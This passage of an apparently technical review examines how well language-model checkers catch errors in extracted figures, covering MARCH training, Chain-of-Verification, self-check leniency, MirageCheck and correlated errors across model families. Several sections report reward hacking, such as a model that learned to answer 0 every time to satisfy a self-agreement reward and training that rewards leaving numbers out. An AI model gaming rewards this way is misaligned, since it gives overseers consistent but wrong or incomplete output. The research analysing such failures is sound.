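| 50% | Dysautonomia | Those with the palsy-like form |
| 89% | Muscle jerks that originate in the brain's cortex | Nine with the palsy-like form; tests confirmed the cortical origin in five |
| 78% | A disorder of dreaming sleep | Nine with the palsy-like form |

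The Solver's text named the right group for the 78%, but the Proposer left the group out. For hallucinations, the Solver merged two groups' rates into a range of "52–59%". The Checker's statement of evidence assigns each rate to its own group, which was enough to reveal the mistake, but the merged range passed because the system compares only the numbers.

One example can't show how often this happens, and all five numbers do appear in the sources. But the example does show that a blind checker is not fully independent, because the question it receives contains the Solver's framing of the facts.

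### Training on agreement

All three roles run on the same base model with different prompts. Most of the experiments use Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. Li and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

For each question, the Checker produces several answers, and the most common one counts. Writing aᵢ for the Solver's number and âᵢ for the Checker's majority answer to question i, the reward is

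R = 0 if aᵢ = âᵢ for every i, and −1 otherwise

A single mismatch therefore lowers the reward as much as ten would. The Solver's text and the Checker's answers both receive this reward. The Proposer's questions receive no reward, but its behaviour can still change because it shares their network.

Training needs questions and documents but no reference standard, so the method takes little work to apply in a new field. One version of the model was trained on 4,721 biomedical questions and another on 9,000 general-knowledge questions that require combining information from several documents.

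The Solver and the Checker receive the full reward for matching answers even when both misread a table in the same way, and training then makes that misreading more likely. The majority vote doesn't prevent this when the model makes the same mistake nearly every time. Hiding the first answer doesn't prevent it either, because a model that solves a problem again without seeing its first attempt often repeats the error.

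### Results and ablations

In the tests, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, judged how well the trained model's own answers agreed with the documents. Li and colleagues don't report how often the Checker passed wrong numbers or rejected right ones, so the results give little evidence of how well it would filter finished extractions.

The average share of consistent answers across RAGTruth and FaithBench, two collections of tests for unsupported statements, rose from 55.2% to 74.9% after biomedical training and to 75.2% after general training. On FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a single document fully supports an answer, the score rose from 57.1% to 85.2% after biomedical training and to 80.1% after general training.

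The size of the first gain is uncertain because the untrained model has two different reported scores on the part of RAGTruth that involves describing structured data. Its score is 48.67% in the main results but 28.67% in the ablation table, which shows the effect of changing or removing parts of the method. Each table's average uses its own value, so the discrepancy is more than a misprint in one cell. With the lower value, the untrained model's average would be 50.2% and the gain would be about 25 points instead of 20.

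Li and colleagues also saved a copy of the model every 20 training steps and reported the one with the best average on the test benchmarks. This favours the trained model somewhat but is unlikely to explain a 20-point gain.

The ablations compare training only the Solver's outputs with training both the Solver's and the Checker's. The last row below is the average accuracy on three sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages.

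| Test | Untrained | Biomedical, Solver only | Biomedical, both | General, Solver only | General, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, summaries | 71.3% | 80.6% | 83.3% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| RAGTruth, structured data | 28.7% | 51.3% | 58.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| RAGTruth, questions | 63.3% | 80.5% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| FACTS Grounding | 57.1% | 77.1% | 81.5% | 80.1% | 76.6% |
| Multi-passage questions | 19.3% | 29.2% | 35.7% | 31.6% | 37.8% |

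Training the Solver alone produced most of the improvement in faithfulness to the documents. Training the Checker as well added a few points when the training questions were biomedical. When they were general, it added almost nothing on RAGTruth and lowered the FACTS score by 3.5 points. The 80.1% in the main results for general training is the Solver-only score. Training both roles helped most clearly on the multi-passage questions, where accuracy rose by more than six points in both versions.

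The all-or-nothing reward worked better than a penalty proportional to the share of mismatched numbers. With general training of both roles, the all-or-nothing reward averaged 61.3% over the seven tests and the proportional penalty averaged 55.5%. With biomedical training of both roles, a reward of 1 for a full match and 0 otherwise scored 8.6 points lower than a reward of 0 for a full match and −1 otherwise. Li and colleagues suggest that a penalty corrects errors more strongly. But these two schemes rank every pair of answers identically, so the gap must come from the mechanics of the training or from chance. Differences of a few points elsewhere in the ablations therefore deserve caution.

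Reinforcement learning of any kind might have produced some of the gain. Li and colleagues also trained Llama with a general-purpose reward model, which scores answers for helpfulness and harmlessness and isn't tuned for faithfulness to documents. In the biomedical comparison, this training alone raised accuracy on the multi-passage questions from 19.3% to 44.7%, more than MARCH alone achieved. Adding MARCH raised it to 49.6%. They give no RAGTruth or FACTS scores for the general-purpose training, so we can't tell how much of the 20 points it would have produced.

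### Whether hiding the answer made the difference

In every version of MARCH in the paper, the Checker works without seeing the Solver's answer. This includes the Solver-only version, where the Checker's answers still determine the reward. The ablations change the reward, the training data, the trained roles and the base model, but they never change what the Checker sees, so the gain can't be attributed to hiding the Solver's answer. Testing this would require a comparison with a Checker that is trained in the same way but sees that answer.

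An earlier method did vary what the checking step could see. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model draft an answer, write questions to check the draft, answer them and then revise. They tested several ways of answering the questions with Llama 65B:

- In the joint version, the model writes the questions and their answers in one go, with the draft in view.
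- In the two-step version, a new prompt contains all the questions but not the draft.
- In the factored version, each question gets its own prompt, again without the draft.

| Version | Lists from Wikidata, precision | Lists from Wikipedia categories, precision | Short factual questions, F1 | Biographies, factual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
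| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | not tested | not tested |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |

Hiding the draft helped in every comparison, although each set of lists had fewer than 60 questions. The two-step version comes closest to isolating the effect because it keeps the questions together and mainly removes the draft. With the draft hidden, the average number of wrong names per Wikidata list fell from 0.98 to 0.68, while right names barely changed, from 0.41 to 0.38. The drafts averaged 0.59 right names per list, so checking also discarded about a third of the correct answers.

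Dhuliawala and colleagues also compared open-ended questions with yes-or-no questions that contain the claim. With separate prompts on the Wikipedia lists, precision was 0.22 for open-ended questions and 0.19 for yes-or-no questions. In some examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true. Asking a checker for a single figure without showing it the first answer is a form of open-ended question.

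These results may not carry over to figure extraction, because the model answered from memory and most items were names or other facts. Asking about one fact at a time can improve recall from memory but help little when the model has the source. A later variant, *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers the questions from retrieved documents and searches for more when its confidence is low, which could help when the first set of pages lacks the figure.

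In a more recent experiment, *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) gave agents questions about small data tables and secretly corrupted the first relevant tool result, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store. The original table stayed intact, so the agent could still find the right answer. On 118 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, one run was right 89% of the time. A second run that didn't see the first answer reached 100%, while a second run that was given the first answer as an untrusted claim and told to check it reached only 90%.

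Much of this gap may come from the scoring, so it may be weaker support for a blind check than it looks. When people scored 20 of the tasks, they found both the blind and the informed second runs right every time, whereas the automatic scorer had given the informed run 80%. The two runs also had different instructions, so even a real gap would not isolate the effect of hiding the first answer.

Tao and Yin also ran a more tightly controlled comparison on 24 tasks, twice each. With correct new evidence, agents that started afresh were right in all 48 runs, and agents that could see the earlier transcript, including its corrupted evidence, were right in 47 of 48. When the new evidence was corrupted too, neither group got any right. On these simple tasks, access to correct evidence mattered far more than whether the agent had seen the first attempt.

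Withholding the extractor's answer from the checker is still a reasonable default when the check needs only a short question and little extra reading, because it removes one known source of error. An operator with a few hundred hand-checked figures could measure the benefit by giving the same checker the same questions with and without that answer.

### Agreement without accuracy

Training a model to agree with itself can make it less accurate. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model earned rewards when its answers to a mathematics problem matched its own most common answer. After extended training, the reward suddenly rose while accuracy on unseen problems collapsed, because the model had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were right.

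*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science problems that correctly worked out in its reasoning that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about the maximum speed of a wheel. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed on 0. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers have not settled when training without reference answers works.

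MARCH is less exposed to this failure than those systems. Its Checker has to find a number in the documents, and the Solver and Checker perform different tasks, so they can't both succeed by always giving the same answer. Scores from an outside judge also rose, so agreement did track faithfulness, at least in the copies of the model that Li and colleagues reported. But those copies came from short runs. At 32 questions per step, one pass through the data takes about 150 steps for the biomedical version and 280 for the general one, while the model that always answered 0 had trained for 846 steps. Choosing the best copy on the test benchmarks would also hide a decline late in training.

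A subtler way to earn the reward is to leave numbers out. If each number has an independent 95% chance of matching, an answer with ten numbers avoids the penalty 60% of the time, and an answer with three avoids it 86% of the time. An answer with no numbers can't have a mismatch, so under the formula as written it always gets the best reward.

Li and colleagues saw the average number of questions fall during training in every version, and it fell faster when they trained both roles. We can't tell from the question counts whether the Solver wrote fewer numbers or the Proposer asked about fewer of them. Leaving out information does little to lower scores on tests such as FACTS Grounding, because a shorter answer contains fewer claims that could lack support. But the model's accuracy on the multi-passage questions rose, so it hadn't simply stopped giving information.

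They address this by telling the Proposer to write a minimum number of questions, such as three. This kept the count much more stable, but they don't report whether it made the answers more accurate or more complete. With a minimum of three, the Proposer can also skip seven numbers in an answer that contains ten. For figure extraction, a fixed list of fields to extract would be a stronger safeguard, because a blank from the extractor would count as a mismatch whenever the checker found a value.

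## When the checker is the same model as the extractor

MARCH uses one base model for every role, and so do many simpler systems, because changing a prompt is easier than adding another model. Experiments suggest that models accept their own wrong answers more often than those of other models, and that they usually repeat a mistake when they retry a question without seeing their first answer. But these experiments used medical images and reasoning problems, not figures in documents. A strong model that checks itself can also still find more errors than a weaker, different model.

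### How a same-model check can fail

Suppose the extractor reports 2025 revenue as $4,537 million, which is the 2024 figure, instead of $4,812 million, and a checker built on the same base model accepts it. The checker may have confused the columns in the same way as the extractor. It may have been able to find the correct figure on its own, but seeing the extractor's answer led it to the wrong column. Or it may accept almost any answer that looks reasonable.

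The remedies differ. Another base model may avoid a repeated misreading, hiding the answer prevents it from swaying the checker, and a demand for specific evidence may reduce leniency. Four tests help to tell the causes apart:

| Test | If the checker repeats misreadings | If the answer sways it | If it is lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the source again with the answer hidden | Same wrong figure | Right figure | Right figure |
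| Judges its own and other models' wrong answers | Accepts its own more often | Accepts both about equally | Accepts both about equally |
| Judges two contradictory answers | Accepts only the one it would give | Accepts both | Accepts both |
| Reports what it reads, with and without the answers in view | No change | Its reading changes | No change |

### Six models judge each other's errors

Jin and colleagues ran versions of all four tests on six small vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each model answered five sets of questions about medical images, such as what organ a scan shows or which side a finding is on. It then judged its own answers in a fresh context.

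The table below shows how often each model accepted its own answers. The shares for right answers are calculated from the published balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. The last column compares each model's own errors with those of the other five models.

| Model | Own wrong answers accepted | Own right answers accepted | Odds of accepting an own error, relative to others' errors |
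|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 64% | 2.4 times |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 70% | 3.2 times |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 80% | 2.3 times |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77% | 83% | 8.5 times |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 93% | 5.4 times |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 92% | 97% | 4.4 times |

On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers and about 81% of their right ones, so acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 1.15. If the extractor is right 95% of the time, this check would raise precision to 95.6%.

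Leniency accounts for much of this. In 255 cases, Phi-4 had accepted an answer but gave a different one when it tried the question again. When asked to judge both answers, it accepted both in 187 cases (73%). Where the two answers were "yes" and "no", it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases. In another test, the researchers replaced each image with the most similar one in the same collection. The models still accepted 74% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 80% of the right ones. Some replacements may have shown the same finding, but the small difference suggests that many verdicts depended little on the details that made an answer right or wrong.

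Leniency alone can't explain the last column of the table, because the statistical analysis allowed for checkers that accept more answers in general. It also allowed for models whose errors are easier to believe and for questions that a particular checker finds hard. Each of the six models judged all 20,394 wrong answers without knowing which model had written them, which gave 122,364 verdicts. If a checker accepts half of other models' errors, odds 2.3 times as high mean that it accepts 70% of its own, and odds 8.5 times as high mean that it accepts about 90%.

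A model may prefer its own answers, right or wrong. Jin and colleagues tested this with 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, models accepted their own right answers 10.5 percentage points more often than other models' right answers, and their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers. So more than half of the extra acceptance of their own wrong answers seems to come from a general preference for their own answers. The remaining 7.1 points (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0) come largely from Gemma, for which the difference was 26 points, compared with an average of 3.3 points for the other five models.

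A model could show this preference without recognising its own style. It tends to give the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, and it will probably rate the same answer highly when it sees it again.

### Trying again with the answer hidden

Hiding the answer did little to correct these errors. When the models answered the same questions again without seeing their first answers, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the known error or were compatible with it. In a sample of 1,503 wrong answers, the second answer was right in only 125 cases (8.3%) and was wrong in a different way or unclear in another 240 (16.0%).

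The settings may have made repetition more likely. In at least one of these tests, the models used the original prompt at temperature zero, which makes a model pick its most probable next word at each step. A higher temperature or a reworded question might have produced more varied answers.

Seeing an answer swayed the models only slightly. In one experiment, a model reported what it saw in the image, and a later step used that report to choose between two answers. Showing the model both answers while it looked at the image raised the false acceptance rate by 3.0 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.6). Hiding the draft answer helped more in the Chain-of-Verification experiments, where the model answered from memory.

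A blind check is also limited by how well the model reads the source. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes judges that first answer the question themselves and then use their answer as a reference. This works better when the judge's own answer is right, but when it is wrong, the judge can penalise correct answers. A same-model checker that misreads a table the way the extractor did can therefore approve the wrong figure, and can reject the right one if the extractor happens to produce it on a second attempt.

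### Feeding the verdicts back for five rounds

Many systems use the checker's verdict to decide what to do next, so a false acceptance can end the search for an error. Jin and colleagues tested this with a loop in which a model answers, a fresh copy judges the answer, and the model answers again after reading the verdict and explanation. They followed 6,000 answers through up to five rounds.

Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the collection, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right. By the end, the checker had accepted a wrong answer at least once in 87.7% of the cases that began with an error. If each round independently had a 71% chance of acceptance, that share would exceed 99%, so the later verdicts partly repeated earlier ones.

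The prompt may have contributed to the fall in accuracy. It asks for "a corrected answer" even when the model judges the previous answer correct, which could push it to change a right answer. An extraction system can avoid this by leaving accepted figures unchanged. It would still keep any wrong figures that the checker accepted, and more rounds of checking would not help, because the system would not recheck accepted figures.

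### Checking the difference between two answers

Jin and colleagues' repair, MirageCheck, asks the model about one visible difference between an accepted answer and a rival. The process uses the same base model throughout:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer, which produces the rival.
2. It compares the two answers, without the image, and writes a neutral question about what would distinguish them.
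3. In a fresh context, it answers that question from the image without seeing either answer.
4. It receives this observation and the two answers in random order, and chooses the answer that the observation supports. If this isn't the accepted answer, the system withdraws the acceptance.

For the revenue example, the two answers would be 4,537 and 4,812, and the question might be "Which year is above each number in the revenue row?" The model then has to report both headings, so it can't confirm 4,537 just by finding it on the page.

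MirageCheck's false acceptance rate was either 14.6 or 19.4 points lower than that of the closest competing method, which has the model describe the relevant visual evidence before it sees the answer. The paper gives both figures, from two tables that should average the same results. The corresponding gains in balanced accuracy are 2.6 and 3.5 points. In the five-round loop, MirageCheck prevented most of the damage but corrected few answers. It kept accuracy at 41.3% and halved the share of initial errors that the checker ever accepted, to 42.7%.

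A small experiment supports the idea behind the method. The researchers asked five models to check whether a marked region was, for example, in the left or right half of an image. The models were correct in 48% of attempts with no extra information, 57% when given the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when given an accurate but irrelevant coordinate. So extra information helps only if it separates the right answer from the wrong one.

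MirageCheck also rejects more right answers. On one collection, it accepted 40.3% of wrong answers, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary check, but rejected 31.4% of right ones, compared with 14.8%. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 extracted figures were wrong, the ordinary check would flag about 14 wrong figures and 141 right ones, and MirageCheck would flag about 30 wrong and 298 right. A reviewer using MirageCheck would find about twice as many errors but have to read about twice as many flagged figures, and with either check only about one flag in eleven would point to an error.

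MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer. It accepted 56% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over nine ordinary checks accepted 76%. But the ordinary checks ran at temperature zero, where a model gives nearly the same verdict each time, so this was a weak test of what the extra calls could achieve. MirageCheck can also do little when the second answer repeats the first, because it then has no rival answer to test.

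### The same model, the same family and other families

Lu and colleagues compared checkers on a wider range of models and on tasks in logic, mathematics and general knowledge. They measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than the original ones, which they call verifier gain. This gain was smallest when a model checked itself, slightly larger when it checked another model from the same family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family.

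More capable models did not benefit more from checking their own answers. As a model's own accuracy rose, it became more likely to accept wrong answers from itself or other models in its family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Self-checking helped the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models but did almost nothing for Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models.

One explanation is that the newer models already check their work as they answer. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If the extractor has already reconsidered the column headings, a separate pass by the same model may add little.

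The pattern is also partly arithmetic. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from checking itself, but it could add up to 40 by checking other models that average 60%. A strong model's remaining errors also got past its own reasoning, so they are harder for it to detect. Jin and colleagues' design deals with this better because it compares different models' wrong answers and adjusts for how believable they are.

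Lu and colleagues count DeepSeek and Qwen2.5 as separate families, but the DeepSeek models in their study are Qwen networks that DeepSeek trained further on output from its R1 model. Models from different families in this study can therefore be related. When choosing a checker, the similarity between two models' answers may be a better guide than the developer's name. In pairs from different families, the more alike the two models' written solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted and the smaller the gain from checking. An operator could compare a few hundred outputs from two candidate models before choosing a checker.

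### When a strong model beats a weaker outsider

A checker from another model family is useful only if it can recognise the errors. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with proofs for recent mathematical olympiad problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, and people with mathematical training graded all 1,860 steps. Language models then judged the same steps. The last column below applies the formula from the first section, (1 − r)/a, to the results.

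| Checker | Wrong steps passed | Right steps flagged | Factor by which acceptance multiplies the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.3% | 5.7% | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4% | 11.9% | 4.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38.3% | 5.5% | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3% | 2.5% | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.9% | 1.6% | 1.1 |

These rates cover proofs from all three authors. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted most wrong steps and did especially badly on proofs by the two stronger models. A second GPT-5 therefore checked GPT-5's proofs better than Claude Sonnet 4 did.

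Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at finding errors in Gemini's proofs, so Gemini may have missed its own errors because they were subtle, not because it has a blind spot for its own mistakes. Gemini did show some preference for its own work, passing 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's.

Longer reasoning improved a checker more than repeating quick checks did. gpt-oss-20B's balanced F1, the harmonic mean of its success rates on right and wrong steps, rose from 59.7% to 70.9% when it reasoned at length. A majority vote over up to 16 quick checks by the same model barely changed its score. If an operator has only one model, one long check is probably a better use of compute than several short ones.

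A model can check its own work less strictly than other models' work and still be stricter than an outside checker. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), GPT-5.2 checked solutions to science problems for improper shortcuts and flagged 35.3% of its own and 41.9% of other models'. Two auditors from other developers flagged 21.6% of GPT-5.2's solutions. Using either of them instead would have removed any favouritism but produced fewer flags, and it isn't clear which auditor's flags were more accurate.

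In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared reviews of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by the model that wrote them and by other models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 texts and planted five errors in each. With the same prompt, a fresh session of Opus had an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.4 and 27.0% for the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither of the other models differed significantly from Opus.

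One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Opus. The mixed pair did only slightly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, finding 82 of the 145 errors in that comparison to their 76, and the difference could be chance. Much of the gain over two Opus reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being better at finding errors. Song notes that 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the first run were in English, while the scoring program looked for Korean keywords, so it may have missed some correct findings. Because Opus planted the errors deliberately, the study doesn't test whether Opus overlooks mistakes it makes by accident.

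### What carries over to figures in a table

Models are probably lenient when checking extracted figures too, because this leniency has already appeared in extraction tasks. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, the model missed swapped rows and columns and accepted three of four random pieces of text. People had planted these errors, so a preference for its own answers can't explain why the model missed them.

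The exact rates probably won't carry over to other models and tasks. The medical-image models were small and answered only about 41% of the questions correctly in the feedback experiment. Jin and colleagues found that five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general images than on medical ones. A current large model reading a clean text table may do much better than these results suggest.

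Repeated misreadings also seem likely with scientific papers, but perhaps less often than with images. Romanov and colleagues' models were wrong on 11.0% of items in an average run over papers, and on 4.4% of items in all five runs. An item that was wrong in one run would be wrong again in another run of the same model 53% to 65% of the time, depending on how the other errors were spread. For the medical images, that share was 92%. If the two wrong readings of a paper differed, a blind check would still flag the figure.

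The type of error probably also matters. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on tasks where checking is easier than solving, such as Sudoku, than on tasks where the checker needs the same knowledge as the solver. A checker can easily confirm that 4,872 is not in the revenue table, but to decide whether 4,537 belongs to 2025, it has to interpret the columns again, just as the extractor did. A same-model checker should therefore be better at catching misread digits and invented values than at catching wrong periods or rows.

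Seeing the extractor's answer can also help by giving the checker a place to start. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), a grader received the document, the list of fields and the extracted values, and returned its own corrected values. On difficult cases, the grader's values matched the reference 76.6% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the extractor's. This result compares a grader with an extractor, so it doesn't show whether a grader on another base model would do better.

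The PET project comes closest to a direct test on figures. In three of the nine pairings that bin Javaid and colleagues tried, a model audited its own records. But people reviewed records from only the chosen pair, and the automatic scoring doesn't penalize mixed-up runs enough to show which checker catches them. The Leiden thesis tested a model checking its own extractions and found no detectable gain, but it didn't compare this with an outside checker.

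Jin and colleagues' design would work well for figures. An operator could run two or three extractors on the same filings, collect a few hundred wrong figures and an equal number of correct ones from each, then have every model judge all of them without being told which extractor produced them. At an error rate of 5%, finding 200 wrong figures from one extractor means hand-checking about 4,000. Starting with the most difficult tables would take less work, but the resulting rates would apply to those tables, not to the whole set of filings.

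## Errors that different models share

Models built on different base models still tend to be wrong on the same items, even though the checker is not biased toward the extractor's answers. Three studies, none of which measured figure extraction, found an average error correlation between model families of 0.26 to 0.39. Two extractors can also share an error for reasons unrelated to their models, such as when conversion software garbles a table before either one reads it.

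### Choosing the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 349 models on Hugging Face's public leaderboard and 71 on Stanford University's, Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. They then used regression to estimate how much each feature the models shared adds to that rate.

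| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of the same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of the same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On Helm, models' accuracy mattered far more than their developer to how often they made the same errors. Two strong models from different companies would agree on their errors more often than two average models from one company. This complicates the choice of a checker, because the most capable candidates are also the most alike in their mistakes. Choosing models from different companies also doesn't guarantee different errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on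 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

The comparison with random picking exaggerates the role of shared training, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026), about two-thirds of physics students' wrong answers were options that express a known misconception.

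Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that two models' wrong answers coincide up to 3.2 times as often as they would if spread evenly over the wrong options. They therefore used the other 36 models in their study to estimate how strongly each question attracts particular wrong answers. Pairs still shared more wrong answers than this baseline predicted. Among the most similar fifth of pairs, the excess was 17% of the largest possible excess, compared with 9% among the least similar fifth. Some of the excess comes from hard questions, because the baseline treats a model as equally likely to fail on every question.

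### How many votes a panel is worth

The effective number of votes summarises what correlation costs a group of models. For n models whose errors have an average correlation ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the n correlated ones. If ρ is 0, all n votes count separately, and if ρ is 1, they count as one vote.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 items, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people on each item served as the reference answer. The mean correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, one extractor and one checker would be worth 1.44 votes, and adding more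 models could not raise the total above 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The published counts imply that all nine gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 51, and that unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

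Scarinci and colleagues' product-description panel, which combined seven models with three prompts each, did better. With a mean correlation of 0.36, its 21 configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but their majority vote was right on 95.2% of items, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration. Changing the model helped more than changing the prompt. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, and one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%.

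The panel's lead may be smaller than it looks. Scarinci and colleagues accepted 88.9% of their reference labels without human review because the panel agreed with those labels. An audit suggests that about 2% of all the labels are wrong as a result. On those items, the panel gets credit for a wrong answer, and a configuration that correctly disagreed with it is marked wrong.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models on true and false claims. Most verdicts came from two types of simple classifier that read the models' internal activity, not from the models' written answers. The table compares the paper's correlations with those from the two panels.

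| Study | Task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Relation between two sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first classifier | True or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second classifier | True or false claims | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | Product descriptions | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Each family in the product-description panel has only one model, so the 0.53 compares a model with itself under a different prompt. The other rows compare different models from the same family, and there the benefit of switching families is only 0.05 to 0.10. Individual pairs vary much more than that. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Gemini's correlation with Llama 4 Scout was only 0.16.

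### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Part of this correlation comes from hard items, as Eckhardt and Lee's argument predicts. Of the 51 items that all nine of Kohli's models got wrong, 36 were among the third of items on which people disagreed most. On 22 of them, fewer than half of the 100 people had chosen the reference answer. But difficulty for people doesn't explain all of the correlation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

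Wrong answer keys have a similar effect, because models that all give the right answer then appear to share an error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions on a high-school exam. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that newer benchmarks contained faulty keys copied from older ones, including MMLU-Pro, a widely used set of exam questions.

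When models are accurate, a few mistakes in the answer key can produce a large measured correlation between their errors, even if the models err independently. Suppose two models each err independently on 3% of questions, and the key is wrong on another 2%. Each model then appears to be wrong on about 5% of questions, and both appear wrong on about 2%. The measured correlation is close to 0.4.

Faulty benchmark questions could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement on errors, because they make up more of models' apparent mistakes as models improve. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that benchmark faults accounted for 0% to 93% of leading models' apparent errors, depending on the benchmark, and for at least 75% on more than half of the benchmarks. Faulty labels can't be the full explanation, however. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation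 of 0.28 between models' yes-or-no answers on a set of simple, nearly error-free statements, compared with 0.24 on the set with the least reliable labels.

If the person who built a test's reference standard copied a figure from the wrong row, two extractors that read the right row will appear to share an error. Evaluators should therefore recheck every figure on which the extractors agree with each other but not with the reference, which is quick, before estimating how correlated the extractors' errors are.

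### When two extractors return the same wrong number

A multiple-choice question with four options has three wrong answers, so two wrong answers chosen at random match a third of the time. Two random four-digit numbers match about once in 9,000 tries.

The more common error is to pick a real number from the wrong place, which leaves far fewer possible wrong answers. An extractor looking for the imaginary company's 2024 revenue might return the 2025 total, the product revenue, the service revenue or the fourth-quarter revenue. Two extractors that each picked one of these four at random would match a quarter of the time. In practice, one wrong answer is usually more likely than the rest, so they would match more often. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), which tested models on different renderings of the same content, found that wrong answers were typically spread over the equivalent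 of only 1.3 to 1.5 alternatives.

*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on extracted fields. It tested which signals separate right values from wrong ones when Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read invoices and advertising order forms. Asking one model five times worked poorly because many errors were the same every time. A score based on the legibility of the text, the value's position on the page and rules about its content worked much better, ranking a right value above a wrong one 91% to almost 100% of the time. Adding agreement with the second model raised this rate by less than one percentage point for Qwen on all three sets of documents, and lowered it slightly for Gemini on one. A second model may therefore add little once a system already has good evidence from the page itself.

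A shared error can also start before either model reads anything. Many systems first convert a PDF or scan to text and give that text to both agents. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a benchmark for conversion software, includes faults such as merging two tables under one header and leaving blank a label that spans several rows. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) shows a real case in which such software dropped the label "Social" and its 25% weight from a table but kept the surrounding labels and all three scores.

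Suppose the software drops the heading "2025" from the imaginary company's revenue table, and the next heading moves into its place:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Heading on the page | 2025 | 2024 |
| Heading after conversion | 2024 | blank |
| Total revenue, in millions of dollars | 4,812 | 4,537 |

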